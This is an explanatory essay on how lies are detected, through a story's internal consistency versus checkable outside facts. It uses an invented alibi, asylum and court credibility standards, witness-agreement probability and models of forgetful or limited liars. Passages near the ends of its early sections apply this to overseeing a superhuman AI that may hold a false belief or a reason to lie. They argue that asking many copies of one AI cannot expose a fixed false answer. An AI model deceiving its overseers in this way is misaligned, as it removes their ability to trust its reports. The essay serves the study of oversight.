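# Consistent stories and checkable facts: when is a lie harder to keep up than the truth?

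## What is the difference between a story that agrees with itself and one that agrees with the facts?

Anyone deciding whether to believe an account can test it in two ways. They can check whether its statements could all be true together, and they can compare it with outside evidence such as a document, a measurement or another witness. Detectives, judges and tax inspectors do both, usually in the same conversation. Studies of how well each test works against a liar come from the law of evidence, the psychology of deception, probability theory and, more recently, research on AI systems whose answers users cannot judge.

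### An alibi in eight claims

Take an invented case. At about half past eight on a Thursday evening someone breaks into a warehouse. The next morning a detective asks Marta, who used to work there, where she was. She makes eight claims:

1. She ate noodles at a counter near her office and left at ten to seven.
2. She paid in cash.
3. She took the 7:10 train to the city centre and went through the station gate with her travel card.
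4. The ride took twenty-five minutes.
5. She saw a film that began at 7:50.
6. The film ended at 9:55.
7. At ten o'clock she rang her husband at home from the pavement outside the cinema.
8. During the film she thought mostly about a quarrel with her sister.

The detective can test Marta's story without leaving the room. He can ask when the train got in and what she did until the film started. A 7:10 train and a twenty-five-minute ride put her in the centre at 7:35, fifteen minutes before the film began. If she had named the 7:40 train, she would have arrived at 8:05 for a film that began at 7:50, and he would need only arithmetic to see that something was wrong. He can also ask her to tell the evening backwards, or ask again an hour later what she ate. Her eight claims make twenty-eight pairs, though most of them, such as the cash and the quarrel, cannot conflict whatever she answers. All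 of these questions compare Marta's statements only with each other. They test **self-consistency**, meaning that the statements of a story do not contradict one another.

He can check the answers to other questions against somebody else's records. He can check which card she used against the train operator's gate log, which number she rang against the phone company's records, and which film she saw against the cinema's schedule. These questions test **agreement with the facts**, which means that the statements match things that exist apart from the story, such as records, measurements and physical traces.

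A story can agree with itself completely and still disagree with the facts. Suppose Marta did all eight things on Wednesday and was at the warehouse on Thursday. She lies only about the day, moving the evening from Wednesday to Thursday. Because the events are real and she keeps them in order, she can describe the noodles and the last scene of the film in as much detail as the detective wants, and he won't find a contradiction by asking how the events fit together. But her story conflicts with Thursday's gate log, which has no entry for her card.

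The other records would help the detective less. If the cinema showed the same film at 7:50 on both days, the schedule would match her account even if she had never gone, since anyone can read a schedule beforehand. She may have rung her husband at ten on Thursday from somewhere else, and a phone record that lists only numbers and times would still fit her story. Her husband may repeat whatever she asked him to say. The gate log is stronger evidence because, unless she lent her card to a friend, she did not control what it recorded. It is an **independent source**: a record, instrument or witness whose content the speaker could not have chosen, altered or predicted. The schedule is not independent because she could have predicted its content, but the detective could still use it to catch a careless liar who named a film the cinema was not showing.

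### Who can check what, and when

A **checkable claim** is one that the questioner can compare with something other than the speaker's word, with effort and expense they can manage. The same claim can therefore be checkable for one questioner and not for another. The detective may be able to get the gate log, but Marta's manager, who suspects that she skipped a late shift, probably cannot, because the train operator has no reason to show him a customer's journeys. Her husband can check the phone call by looking at his own phone, which the manager cannot do.

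The timing of a check matters as much. If the operator deletes gate records after eight weeks, the third claim can be checked in the first week but not in the tenth. The effort required also matters. In a murder case, a detective might watch two days of street-camera footage to see whether Marta left the noodle counter at ten to seven, but for a missing crate of paint he will take her word or drop the matter.

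No one can check the eighth claim, but it may still be true. An honest witness will make many claims like this, because most of what people do and think leaves no record. A careful liar would say she paid in cash, but plenty of people do pay that way.

### Asylum officers and judges list the two tests separately

Asylum claims are especially hard to check because the events happened in another country, and the people best placed to confirm them may be the ones the claimant fled. For claims made since June 2022, British asylum officers use the Home Office's *Assessing credibility and refugee status in asylum claims* (2023). They must decide whether each important fact is more likely true than not, using four kinds of indicator, which are detail, internal consistency, external consistency and plausibility.

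To judge internal consistency, the officer compares the claimant's interview answers, written statements and personal documents with one another. To judge external consistency, the officer compares the account with research on conditions in the country, medical reports, language analysis and similar evidence, and gives the account more weight the more closely it matches them. Detail concerns what a person in the claimed position ought to know. For example, someone who says they helped to lead a party should be able to say more about it than that it wanted freedom and democracy. The Home Office separates the two kinds of consistency slightly differently from the way described above, since it lists statements by the claimant's family under both. That is reasonable, because a wife's statement is separate evidence from her husband's, but the two may have discussed their accounts.

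Asylum officers often have little outside evidence to check a claim against. Claimants may have fled without time to gather papers, or cannot safely ask relatives to send them, and persecutors do not usually put their threats in writing. General research on the country can show whether the police there detain members of a certain party, but seldom whether they detained this man. The Home Office therefore lets officers accept that a claimant was tortured without medical evidence, if the other indicators support it, and accept political activity without independent proof if the account is reasonably detailed, consistent and plausible. In such cases the decision depends on the account itself and the officer's sense of what could happen.

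Contradictions can have innocent causes. Interpreters may translate the same rank as "sergeant" or "captain", dates from Iran or Afghanistan may not correspond to the Gregorian calendar, and trauma disturbs memory. Some contradictions are also trivial. The Home Office gives the example of a man who says he left home at about 09:00 while his wife says 09:30. A serious one would be a claimant who says he supported the opposition when a witness says he supported the government. Officers must give claimants a chance to explain contradictions, but those left unexplained can help to defeat a claim. In August 2026 a British tribunal dismissed the appeal of a Kurdish man from Turkey who said he had been detained, abducted and pressured to inform on a political party. The *Solicitors Journal* reported in *KS v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) that the judge found the cumulative inconsistencies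 in his account material and unresolved, and also thought that such a low-level supporter faced no real risk.

German courts use much the same criteria under fewer names. *An Empirical Analysis of Credibility Assessment in German Asylum Cases* (Baade and Gölz, 2023) examines 236 decisions from 2017. It treats consistency as one criterion that covers both contradictions within the account and contradictions with other evidence. One of its examples is an applicant who told the asylum agency that his attackers carried long sticks and later told the court that they carried long knives, a contradiction a judge can notice without knowing anything about the attack.

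Plausibility doesn't fit neatly under either agreement with itself or agreement with the facts. Baade and Gölz cite a British case about a man who said that he had broken free of one guard, dodged five more and vaulted a two-metre wall without anyone firing at him. The account doesn't contradict itself, and the tribunal had no record of the escape. It compared the story with its own idea of how guards behave, which is a poor substitute for a record when the judge has never seen the prison. Critics call the plausibility criterion subjective because it relies on such expectations.

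The same division appears in lists that judges use outside asylum law. Genn (2016), in *Assessing Credibility*, an article for members of British tribunals, repeats a set of tests from Eggleston's 1978 book on evidence. The first is whether a witness's evidence fits what other evidence clearly shows, and the second is whether it is consistent with itself. A further test is whether it fits what the witness has said on other occasions. For catching a liar, this belongs with self-consistency, because the words are the witness's own even when they come from a transcript. In the United States, the judges in *Jackson v. United States*, an appeal that depended partly on police officers' testimony, quoted a 1963 ruling that credibility includes a testimony's internal consistency and how it "hangs together with other evidence".

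The clearest statement of the difference is in the US Supreme Court's *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City* (1985). A small city in North Carolina had passed over the only woman among eight applicants for recreation director, and she sued. The trial judge found that she was the only applicant the hiring committee had seriously questioned about a spouse's feelings on the job. The finding rested on her testimony and that of the only woman on the committee, though two men on the committee remembered otherwise. An appeals court overturned the finding, and the Supreme Court restored it.

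Under American rules, an appeals court may overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, meaning that the whole of the evidence leaves the court firmly convinced of a mistake. The US Supreme Court has described two ways this can happen even when the judge believed a witness who testified in person. "Documents or objective evidence may contradict the witness' story", or the story may be so internally inconsistent or implausible that no reasonable person would believe it. If the judge chose between witnesses who each told a coherent, plausible story that no outside evidence contradicts, the choice "can virtually never be clear error".

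This rule settles who decides, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge picked the true story. The Court trusted the trial judge because only the judge had seen the witnesses' demeanour and heard their tone of voice. The Home Office forbids its officers to use demeanour at all, and Genn warns tribunals against relying on it, citing experiments in which people spotted lies about as often as chance would predict. When a story is coherent and nobody can check it, demeanour is one of the few clues left, and the Court and the Home Office give their decision-makers opposite instructions about using it.

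### Two claims about the liar's burden

In this report, the **liar's burden** is the extra work or risk that a false account involves and a true one does not. People disagree about where this burden comes from.

One view is that lying is always harder than telling the truth. Real events cannot contradict one another, so an honest witness with a sound memory only has to report them. A liar has to invent each answer and make it fit all the earlier ones, and each new question adds to the work. German asylum courts rely on a related view, the Undeutsch hypothesis, named after the psychologist Udo Undeutsch. It holds that accounts of lived events differ in content from invented ones, because people can retell lived events from memory but must build invented ones from general knowledge. The courts have called the hypothesis scientifically confirmed. Baade and Gölz, however, accept only a general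 link between truthful accounts and the assessment criteria, and note that assessments were wrong about 30 percent of the time in some controlled experiments. They add that assessors in those experiments worked from written transcripts and could not ask questions, which may have made the method look less accurate than it is.

The rival view is that lying becomes a burden only where a claim meets something checkable. Marta's Wednesday evening illustrates this. Her lie was also consistent without effort, because she described real events and changed only the date. A liar who rehearses can partly achieve the same consistency with an invented story. Genn, drawing on the psychologist Paul Ekman, notes that people who can anticipate when they will have to lie can prepare a "seamless and internally consistent story". On this view, the detective's arithmetic catches careless liars, but it takes the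 gate log, or the fear of it, to stop careful ones.

A defender of the first view can reply that Marta's trick has limits. If the detective asks enough about Thursday, such as the weather on her walk to the station or what was in the news on the train, her answers will begin to show that she is describing a different day. But the detective can look up the weather and the news. To support the first view, a defender needs a case in which the liar has prepared, the questioner has no such facts to check, and questioning still separates the liar from the honest witness. If liars in that position do as well as truthful people, the second view is right.

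The disagreement matters for AI. An **overseer** is the person or system that decides whether to accept what an AI says or does. For many tasks the overseer can run the code or look up the answer. But an engineer might ask an AI whether a new type of dam will hold for two hundred years, and the AI might be superhuman in that field, meaning that its answers are better than any its overseers could produce or judge unaided. No one has the ground truth, the correct answer established independently of the AI, and no one will have it in time. The engineer can ask the question in forty different wordings, or ask for the load on each section and see whether the loads add up to the total. These are consistency checks, which compare an AI's answers with one another, and they may be the only tests available. If lying is always harder than telling the truth, enough of these checks should expose a false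 answer. If lying is harder only when claims can be checked against the facts, the engineer is in the same position as the detective on Friday morning, before he had asked anyone for the gate log, and rewording the question more times will not help.

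## Is agreement among unchecked statements evidence that they are true?

Coherentist philosophers think a person has good reason to hold a belief when it fits well with the person's other beliefs. The beliefs must be consistent and also support one another, so that each is more likely if the rest are true. For example, "John was at the scene of the robbery", "John owns a gun of the kind the robber used" and "John paid a large sum into his bank the next day" support one another, although none of them follows from the other two. Foundationalists, the coherentists' main rivals, hold that some beliefs need support from outside the set, for instance from what the person sees.

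### Two objections to trusting a story because it fits together

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a standard objection to coherentism called the isolation objection. According to this objection, fit is a relation among the statements themselves, so it is hard to see why it should be evidence about the world outside them. Marta's story about her evening at the cinema fits together equally well whether she went on Thursday, on Wednesday or never.

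The **alternative systems objection** is that any coherent story has equally coherent alternatives that contradict it. Marta could have told the detective that she spent Thursday evening playing cards at her sister's flat, or that she stayed at home with a cold, and made either story as coherent as the one about the film. At most one of the three is true, but if the detective believed a story because it was coherent, he would have equal reason to believe all three. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, makes a similar point about novels, which are usually untrue but may be more coherent than reality.

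Most coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience, such as what a person seems to see or remember. This leaves open whether agreement among these beliefs can be evidence that they are true if they have no credibility of their own. The best-known debate about this question concerns witnesses.

### Lewis's witnesses

In a 1946 book, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. Each report alone might do little to confirm the story. But there are so many possible false stories that witnesses who make one up separately will hardly ever choose the same one. Lewis compared such a coincidence to drawing the only white marble from a very large number, several times in a row. If the witnesses agree, the most likely explanation is that they are telling the truth.

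Lewis held that agreement is evidence only if each report has some credibility to begin with. He thought it hardly mattered how much, because a questioner with less credible witnesses would only need more of them.

Laurence BonJour, then a coherentist, argued in 1985 that Lewis's example shows that this condition is unnecessary. As long as the witnesses are independent, he wrote, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as "the only available explanation", even if they are all known to be habitual liars. If BonJour is right, a questioner can get to the truth by comparing independent sources, even if none of them deserves any trust at the start.

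### A hundred suspects

Suppose a crime has 100 suspects, exactly one of whom did it, and nothing yet points to anyone, so the probability that it was Smith is 1%. Each witness has a 10% chance of knowing who did it and, if so, names that person. Otherwise, the witness names one of the 100 suspects at random.

If Smith did it, a witness will name him with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. If he did not, a witness will name him only by chance, with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. A report naming Smith is therefore about 12.1 times as likely if he is guilty as if he is innocent. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, the detective should multiply the odds of guilt by that ratio. The odds start at 1 to 99. One report raises them to 12.1 to 99, a probability of about 11%. A second independent report multiplies them by 12.1 again, to about 147 to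 99, or 60%.

The second calculation requires the reports to be **conditionally independent**. This means that if the detective already knew whether Smith did it, learning that the first witness named him would not change how likely the second witness was to name him. Two honest witnesses to the same crime will tend to agree because the crime caused both reports, but neither report influences the other. Conditional independence fails if the second witness copies the first, or if the two have never met but read the same newspaper story.

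| What the detective has heard | Probability that Smith did it |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% |
| One witness names Smith | 10.9% |
| Two independent witnesses name him | 59.7% |
| Three independent witnesses name him | 94.7% |
| Two witnesses name him, and the second copied the first | 10.9% |
| Two witnesses name him, with a 10% chance that the second copied | 18.3% |
| Any number of independent witnesses name him, but none of them can know anything | 1% |

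A small chance that the second witness copied the first makes their agreement much weaker evidence. Without copying, the second witness would name Smith 0.9% of the time if he were innocent. With a 10% chance of copying, that rises to 10.8%, so a match is no longer surprising. Even a 1% chance of copying would lower the probability that Smith is guilty from 60% to 43%.

The detective can also use the agreement to judge whether the witnesses knew the culprit. After the first witness names Smith, the chance that this witness knew the culprit is still 10%, but it rises to 55% when the second witness names Smith too. McGrew (2025) discusses the same effect in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*. She argues that a witness who reports something improbable remains as credible as before if the event was improbable only because it was so specific, like one ticket winning a fair lottery.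 In other cases the witness loses some credibility, which agreement with an independent witness can "give back".

Agreement is also weaker evidence when fewer false stories are possible, as Lewis pointed out. If there were only two suspects, two independent witnesses of the same quality who both named Smith would raise the probability of Smith's guilt from 50% to only 60%, because a guesser would be right half the time. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is weak evidence unless the witnesses are reliable.

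False witnesses may also prefer the same false story. The philosopher William Roche notes in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification* that witnesses who each have a strong reason to accuse Smith will agree without colluding. If half of the uninformed witnesses name Smith because they dislike him, two reports naming him raise the probability that he is guilty from 1% to 1.5%, and twenty raise it only to 35%.

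### Reports that are useless alone are useless together

The last row of the table holds for any number of suspects. Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that two independent reports cannot together raise the probability of a claim if neither does so alone, and Erik Olsson gave a more general proof in 2002. For two reports, let A be the claim that Smith did it, and let E1 and E2 be the reports naming him. P(A | E1) is the probability of A given that the first witness named Smith. Assume the reports are conditionally independent and neither alone changes the probability of A, so P(A | E1) = P(A) and P(A | E2) = P(A).

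1. If E1 leaves the probability of A where it was, E1 must be exactly as likely when A is true as when A is false. Otherwise Bayes's theorem would move the probability up or down. Call this likelihood e1, and call the corresponding likelihood for the second report e2.
2. Because the reports are conditionally independent, the probability of getting both when A is true is e1 × e2. The probability of getting both when A is false is also e1 × e2.
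3. The pair of reports is therefore exactly as likely whether A is true or false. The odds don't move, and P(A | E1, E2) = P(A).

Each additional useless report multiplies both products by the same number, so their ratio doesn't change. On this definition of "no credibility", Lewis was right and BonJour was wrong.

Many people find it hard to accept that agreement among statements is no evidence when each statement alone is no evidence, and an example in Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* shows why. Twenty witnesses, each as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, independently name Smith from among ten suspects. Leaving Smith's probability of guilt at 10% would be absurd, but Olsson and the philosopher Tomoji Shogenji pointed out that each of these witnesses does provide evidence. A truth-teller always names Smith if he is guilty, while a liar has nine innocent people to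 choose from, so he names an innocent Smith only one time in nine. A single report therefore raises the probability that Smith is guilty from 10% to 50%.

A report is worthless here only if liars are nine times as common as truth-tellers. Suppose they are, and three witnesses name Smith. If Smith is innocent, three liars would all name him only once in 729 times. But three truth-tellers are 729 times rarer than three liars, so the two numbers cancel exactly and the agreement is no evidence against Smith. Lewis's marble argument covers how unlikely false witnesses are to agree, and his condition about initial credibility covers how rare truthful ones might be.

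### Can coherentists escape the result?

Roche thinks BonJour used "no credibility" differently, to describe a report that is as likely to be false as true, even if that 50% chance is well above the starting probability of what it claims. On this reading, BonJour's remark about habitual liars is correct. If each of Roche's witnesses lies four times in five, one report raises Smith's probability from 10% to 20%, and five independent reports raise it to 87%. But BonJour then agrees with Lewis, since each report has some weight alone. Roche also argues that coherentists can accept that a source is reliable without accepting that the believer has any reason to trust it. That may save coherentism as a theory of justification, but it doesn't help a detective who has no idea whether his witnesses know anything.

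Huemer later rejected his own argument in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). He now thinks that conditional independence is a stronger condition than coherentists need. They only have to exclude cases like copying, and for that it is enough that, once the first witness has named Smith, the second is more likely to name him if he is guilty than if he is innocent. Two individually useless reports can then together raise the probability that he is guilty. Unfortunately, under these conditions, that probability also rises if neither witness names him.

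To avoid this, Huemer redefines what it means for a single report to be useless. In his new version, the probability that Smith did it stays the same if one witness names Smith and the other does not. All the conditions are now compatible, and agreement counts as evidence. But when the detective has heard only the first witness name Smith, the second will either agree, which would raise the probability, or fail to agree, which would return it to where it started. The detective's probability now should be a weighted average of those two, so it is already above the starting point. The first report therefore had some credibility, in the sense that Olsson's proof uses. Huemer's conditions show that probability theory doesn't refute coherentism, which he still finds implausible for other reasons, but they don't give the detective a way to get evidence from witnesses whose reports are worthless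 alone.

Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the impossibility result has a more practical exception, which is when witnesses agree on incidental details. In the example with ten suspects, where liars are nine times as common as truth-tellers, suppose each witness also says what colour coat the culprit wore. There are ten equally likely colours. Truth-tellers give the real one, and liars pick one at random. If one witness says "Smith, in a green coat", the probability that Smith is guilty is still 10%. If two say it, the probability rises to 53%, because two truth-tellers will always agree about the coat and two liars will usually differ.

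This is an exception, and it explains why detectives interview witnesses separately and ask about things that don't seem to matter. The reports are not conditionally independent in Olsson's sense, because truthful witnesses saw the same coat as well as the same culprit. But the detective must still believe that some witnesses tell the truth and that the liars have not agreed on a coat, since two liars can remove the advantage by talking for a minute beforehand.

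Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, uses a personal experience to argue that agreement can change how people see their sources. One night he noticed an odd shadow in his two-year-old son's room and thought nothing of it. The next day his son said something like "snake", which sounded like play. A few days later his six-year-old daughter, also playing, said "Oh, it's a snake". None of these alone had prompted him to act, but together they led him to search the room, where he found a snake. He compares this to taking a coin from a jar and assuming it is fair. After 723 heads in 1,000 flips, a sensible person drops the assumption, although someone completely certain of it could never do so by Bayes's theorem.

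Poston is probably right about how people notice evidence. But each of the three events was a little more likely with a snake in the room than without one, so they were weak evidence all along. If the children had been looking at a picture book about snakes, the same three events could have seemed to him to fit together just as well, and he would have found no snake.

Some foundationalists, such as James van Cleve in *Can Beliefs Be Justified through Coherence Alone?*, argue that beliefs need more initial credibility than views like Lewis's suppose. In the case of the 100 suspects, if each witness has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knowing the culprit, it would take 49 independent witnesses, all naming Smith, to make him more likely guilty than not. Lewis was right that more agreement can make up for weaker witnesses, but few detectives will ever find 49 independent ones.

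Even with good witnesses, nobody has a way to tell how probable a story is from how well it fits together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two proofs, one by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003 and one by Olsson in 2005, that no general measure of coherence guarantees that the more coherent of two sets of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. Bovens and Hartmann found two sets of three statements for which the reliability of the witnesses determines which set is more probable. Huemer and others object that the proofs don't hold enough other factors equal. In Staffan Angere's computer simulations, more coherent sets were usually more probable under nearly every established measure, so coherence may still be a reasonable rule of thumb. Incoherence is more useful to a questioner, because if two statements contradict each other, at least one is false.

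### One speaker, or many copies of one AI

Agreement adds evidence only when the statements come from more than one source. Huemer compares two witnesses who each say the same thing with one witness who says it twice. Only the two witnesses give the detective more reason to believe it. In the case of the 100 suspects, a witness who named Smith on Monday will name him again on Tuesday whether he knows that Smith did it or guessed on Monday and is sticking to his guess. The probability that Smith did it therefore stays at 11% however often the detective asks him.

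Repeating a question can expose one kind of bad witness. Suppose a witness who doesn't know the answer picks a new name at random each time. He would say "Smith" twice in a row only once in 10,000 attempts, so if a witness does say it twice, the probability that Smith did it rises to 92%. The detective has ruled out a guesser who forgets his guesses, but not one who remembers them or a liar who chose Smith before the interview.

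Copies of one AI are much more like this single witness than like separate ones, because they have the same weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the AI responds. If training has given the AI a false belief about dams, or a reason to lie about them, every copy has it.

Suppose the engineer asks which of 100 joints in the dam will fail first. He thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI knows, a 45% chance that it guesses afresh each time, and a 45% chance that it has one fixed answer unrelated to the truth, whether from a mistake or a lie. If one copy says joint 37, the probability that joint 37 will fail first is 10.9%. If a second copy agrees, the probability rises to 18.9%. If he asks forty copies, or one copy in forty wordings, and every answer is joint 37, the probability is 19.0%.

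It will never go higher, because agreement has already ruled out the possibility that the AI is making a new guess each time, and it cannot distinguish knowledge from a fixed wrong answer. The engineer would learn more from one strain gauge in the dam, if the AI could neither set nor predict its reading.

Agreement between AIs from different companies may be stronger evidence. But companies train them on much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes, and the table shows how much even a small chance of a shared mistake can weaken the evidence. The engineer needs an estimate of that chance to judge how much their agreement should count. Researchers can count shared mistakes only on questions whose answers they already know, which doesn't include his question about the dam.

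## Why should lying be harder than telling the truth if nothing can be looked up?

Suppose the train operator has deleted its gate log and the detective can only ask Marta questions. She was at the warehouse on Thursday, and this time she has no real Wednesday evening to draw on, so she makes up an evening. She has to invent details, remember what she invented, and give consistent answers that persuade the detective to let her go.

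### Inventing details

Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012), in *Learning to Lie*, add that a liar must hold back the truth, which comes to mind first. To measure how long this takes, they asked 42 students in Ghent yes-or-no questions about their day, such as whether they had drunk water. The colour of the on-screen labels showed whether to lie. One group later practised by lying on three questions out of four. Their lies took 222 milliseconds longer than their true answers before the practice, and 53 milliseconds longer during it.

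The researchers then returned to an equal mix of lies and truths. The gap went back up to 180 milliseconds on questions that the students had answered both ways throughout. On the questions they had practised lying about every time, it was only 24 milliseconds, down from 111 at the start. Each group had only fourteen students and their times varied widely, so these figures are imprecise. But the students seem to have become quicker only at the particular lies they had practised, which would be enough for someone rehearsing an alibi.

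Other experiments suggest that practice doesn't remove the delay entirely. *When deception becomes easy* attributes part of the practice effect to switching, since someone who lies most of the time seldom switches between lying and telling the truth. With switching controlled, practice no longer affected speed, and lies took about 80 milliseconds longer than truths in every group. Vendemia, Buzan and Simon-Dack (2005), in *Reaction Time of Motor Responses in Two-Stimulus Paradigms Involving Deception and Congruity*, found that lies were slower whether or not people were prepared to deceive.

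Researchers find a delay of 80 milliseconds only by averaging many key presses, so a detective can't use it. The evidence from conversation is mixed. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* cites some studies in which liars began their answers later than truthful speakers, some that found no difference, and some in which liars began sooner, perhaps because they thought a quick answer would sound more credible.

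To lie about a glass of water, the liar only has to say the opposite of the truth. Inventing a whole evening takes more work, but Marta can do it beforehand. Inventing a long series of reports with the right pattern is harder. In *Keeping your story straight*, Hörner, Mu and Vieille study someone who privately watches a process and reports each state as it occurs. The process is a Markov chain, so the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. They show that counting how often one reported state follows another is not generally enough to catch a liar, so the questioner may have to look for subtler patterns.

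Some lies can't be detected from the pattern of the reports alone. Suppose a patient tells his doctor every day whether his back hurts. Good and bad days are equally common, and each day is like the one before four times in five. If he reports the opposite of the truth every day, his reports will have the same statistics as honest ones. The doctor might catch a patient who made up his bad days carelessly, but only because she already knew, from outside his story, how such pain usually comes and goes.

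### Remembering the lie

The Roman teacher of rhetoric Quintilian wrote that a liar needs a good memory. *Communication with Forgetful Liars* (Jehiel, 2019) builds a mathematical model of what happens when the liar doesn't have one. A suspect knows how innocent he is, on a scale from 0 (fully guilty) to 1 (completely innocent). A detective asks him for this number twice, estimates it and treats him accordingly, so every suspect wants the highest possible estimate. A suspect who told the truth the first time remembers what he said. A suspect who lied still knows the facts but forgets which lie he told, and assumes he said what liars usually say.

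Suppose suspects have five equally likely levels of innocence: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If liars remembered everything, asking twice would add nothing. Everyone would claim to be completely innocent both times, and the detective could only estimate 0.5 for each. If liars are forgetful, one stable outcome is that suspects at 0 and 0.25 claim to be at 1 and everyone else tells the truth. When the detective hears "1" twice, he averages 0, 0.25 and 1 and estimates 0.42, so a suspect at 0.5 does better by being honest. A suspect at 0 who claimed 0.75 would forget his claim, assume he had said 1 like other liars, and contradict himself.

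In this outcome the detective never catches anyone in a contradiction, but the fear of being caught in one keeps most suspects honest. The completely innocent suspect loses most, because the guiltiest suspects tell the same story and the detective puts them all at 0.42. Such misjudgments are less common when there are more levels. With 101 levels instead of five, by the same reasoning, only suspects at the lowest thirteen levels lie. Jehiel proves that as the levels get finer, the detective comes close to learning the truth in almost every case.

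The result depends on what the liar knows about himself. Jehiel also considers a liar who knows how he tends to lie in each situation, perhaps because he has done it many times. This liar can work out what he must have said without remembering it, so the detective may stay far from the truth however fine the levels are. In another version, the liar remembers how innocent he claimed to be but forgets the supporting details. The detective then does better if he varies the order of his questions and which detail he asks about again, because a liar can prepare for a question he expects.

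### Finding a lie that the questioner will accept

Even a liar with a perfect memory has to work out which lie will succeed. Glazer and Rubinstein (2012), in *A Model of Persuasion with Boundedly Rational Agents*, tell the story of M.R., who arrived at a Tel Aviv bar that was full. The hostess explained that once the bar was full, she admitted only people who were meeting a friend inside, so M.R. claimed to have a friend inside. The hostess could not check this, but M.R. would not have known which lie to tell without her explanation.

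Knowing the rules may not be enough for a liar who doesn't think them through. In another of their examples, a committee asks candidates to compare three plans, a, b and c, two at a time. It announces four rules for the answers, which together allow only the two consistent rankings that put b last. Bob ranks the plans a, b, c. One rule requires anyone who prefers a to both of the others to prefer c to b, so he reverses his answer on b and c and passes. Carol's preferences go in a circle, with a over b, b over c, and c over a. The only rule that applies to her requires her to prefer a to c. If she reverses her answer on those two, her ranking becomes a, b, c, and she fails.

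Carol fails because she stops after one correction. Three questions have only eight possible sets of answers, and she could test them all against the rules in a few minutes. Glazer and Rubinstein say that a fully rational candidate would pass whatever his real preferences were.

### Scholars, book titles and the liar's rank

In *Complex Questionnaires*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2014) also study a questioner who keeps the rules secret and cannot verify any answer. Demanding hard evidence, or rewarding and punishing people for what they say, is often too expensive or doesn't work well enough, so they ask what the questioner can do by choosing the questions.

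Suppose a committee wants scholars interested in at least two of the three fields of law, economics and history. An applicant's **profile** is the truth about him that matters to the decision, which only he knows. There are eight possible profiles, from no interest in any field to interest in all three, and the committee wants four of them. A **questionnaire** is a set of yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the applicant's profile belongs to a certain group. The **acceptable responses** are the complete sets of answers that honest applicants with the wanted profiles would give. The committee accepts these and rejects all others, so it decides correctly about honest applicants.

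A dishonest applicant ignores his own profile and tries to guess an acceptable response. He has never seen one in full, but he has noticed some **regularities**, patterns that hold in every acceptable response. His **rank** is the largest number of answers he can combine to predict another. At rank 0, he notices only the questions that all accepted applicants answer the same way. At rank 1, he also notices patterns such as "everyone who said no to law said yes to economics". At rank 2, he also notices when two answers together determine a third. He then chooses at random among all the responses that fit the patterns he has noticed.

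Glazer and Rubinstein compare a liar to a gatecrasher at a party. He may notice that all the guests wear military uniforms, and even that every white uniform has a navy emblem, but he can't copy any one guest's outfit exactly.

If the committee simply asks about each of the three fields, there are eight possible responses, and the four with at least two yeses are acceptable. No question has the same answer in all four, so a liar of rank 0 notices no pattern and succeeds half the time. A liar of rank 1 notices that anyone who says no to one field must say yes to the other two. Only the four acceptable responses fit this pattern, so he always succeeds.

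The committee could instead ask whether the applicant knows each of three books. *Sex and Reason* is by Richard Posner, a scholar of law and economics. *The Book Club Murder* is by Lawrence Friedman, who works on law and history, and *Which Road to the Past?* is by the economic historian Robert Fogel. Suppose that scholars know all the books whose two fields both interest them, and only those. A scholar interested in all three fields will then know all three books, and one interested in exactly two fields will know one. The acceptable responses are therefore three yeses or a single yes.

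A liar of rank 1 gets no help from these patterns. Among accepted applicants who said yes to Posner, for example, some said yes to Friedman and some said no. All eight responses look possible to him, so his chance of success falls to one half. A liar of rank 2 can see that any two answers determine the third, because the number of yeses must be odd, so he always succeeds.

The committee can do better by adding four questions. One asks whether the applicant is interested in all three fields, and each of the others asks whether he is interested in a particular pair but not the third. A liar of rank 1 notices that a yes to any of these determines the answers to all the other questions, but he doesn't notice that the answer to one of them must be yes. Twelve responses fit what he knows, and only four of them are acceptable.

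| Questionnaire | Liar of rank 0 | Liar of rank 1 | Liar of rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three direct questions | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Three book titles | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Book titles and four questions about exact combinations | 3% | 33% | 100% |

One of Glazer and Rubinstein's two main results is that, against the best questionnaire, the chance that a liar of a given rank succeeds depends only on how many profiles the committee wants to accept, not on how many it wants to reject. A liar of rank 1 always succeeds if there are one or two acceptable profiles. With three, the committee can limit his chance to 75%, and with four, to 33%.

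The other result is that when there are many acceptable profiles, the committee can make it almost impossible for a liar of any fixed rank to succeed. With more acceptable profiles, it can ask more questions whose answers seem unrelated, so the liar sees no pattern and has to guess. Suppose there are ten acceptable profiles and the committee asks twenty questions. Each question is true of a different group of five of the ten acceptable profiles, and one profile belongs to every group. A liar of rank 1 finds no patterns. There are more than a million possible responses and at most ten are acceptable, so his chance of guessing one is about one in 100,000.

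A badly chosen question may reveal a new pattern and help the liar, so the committee can't add questions freely. No questionnaire will stop a liar whose rank is at least one less than the number of acceptable profiles, so with ten acceptable profiles a liar of rank 9 always succeeds.

### The burden comes from the liar's limits

Glazer and Rubinstein note that a liar who knew all the acceptable responses would always choose one of them, and "the principal would be helpless". The principal is the questioner, here the committee. The liar wouldn't need the whole list, because one successful applicant could tell him her answers, or he could hear that the committee wants broad scholars and find out what the books are about. The model rules out both by assuming that he can't copy an accepted response or work out from the answers which profiles the committee wants.

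If nobody can check any answer, how hard it is to lie depends on the limits of the particular liar. An impostor can say yes to Posner and no to the other two books as easily as a lawyer with an interest in economics can. The hard part for him is working out which response to give, and that depends on his intelligence and what he has heard. In the same way, Jehiel's suspects get into trouble because they forget, and a liar could avoid that trouble with a notebook. Marta would find it easier to invent an evening if she prepared, and she would have almost no difficulty if she borrowed a real one.

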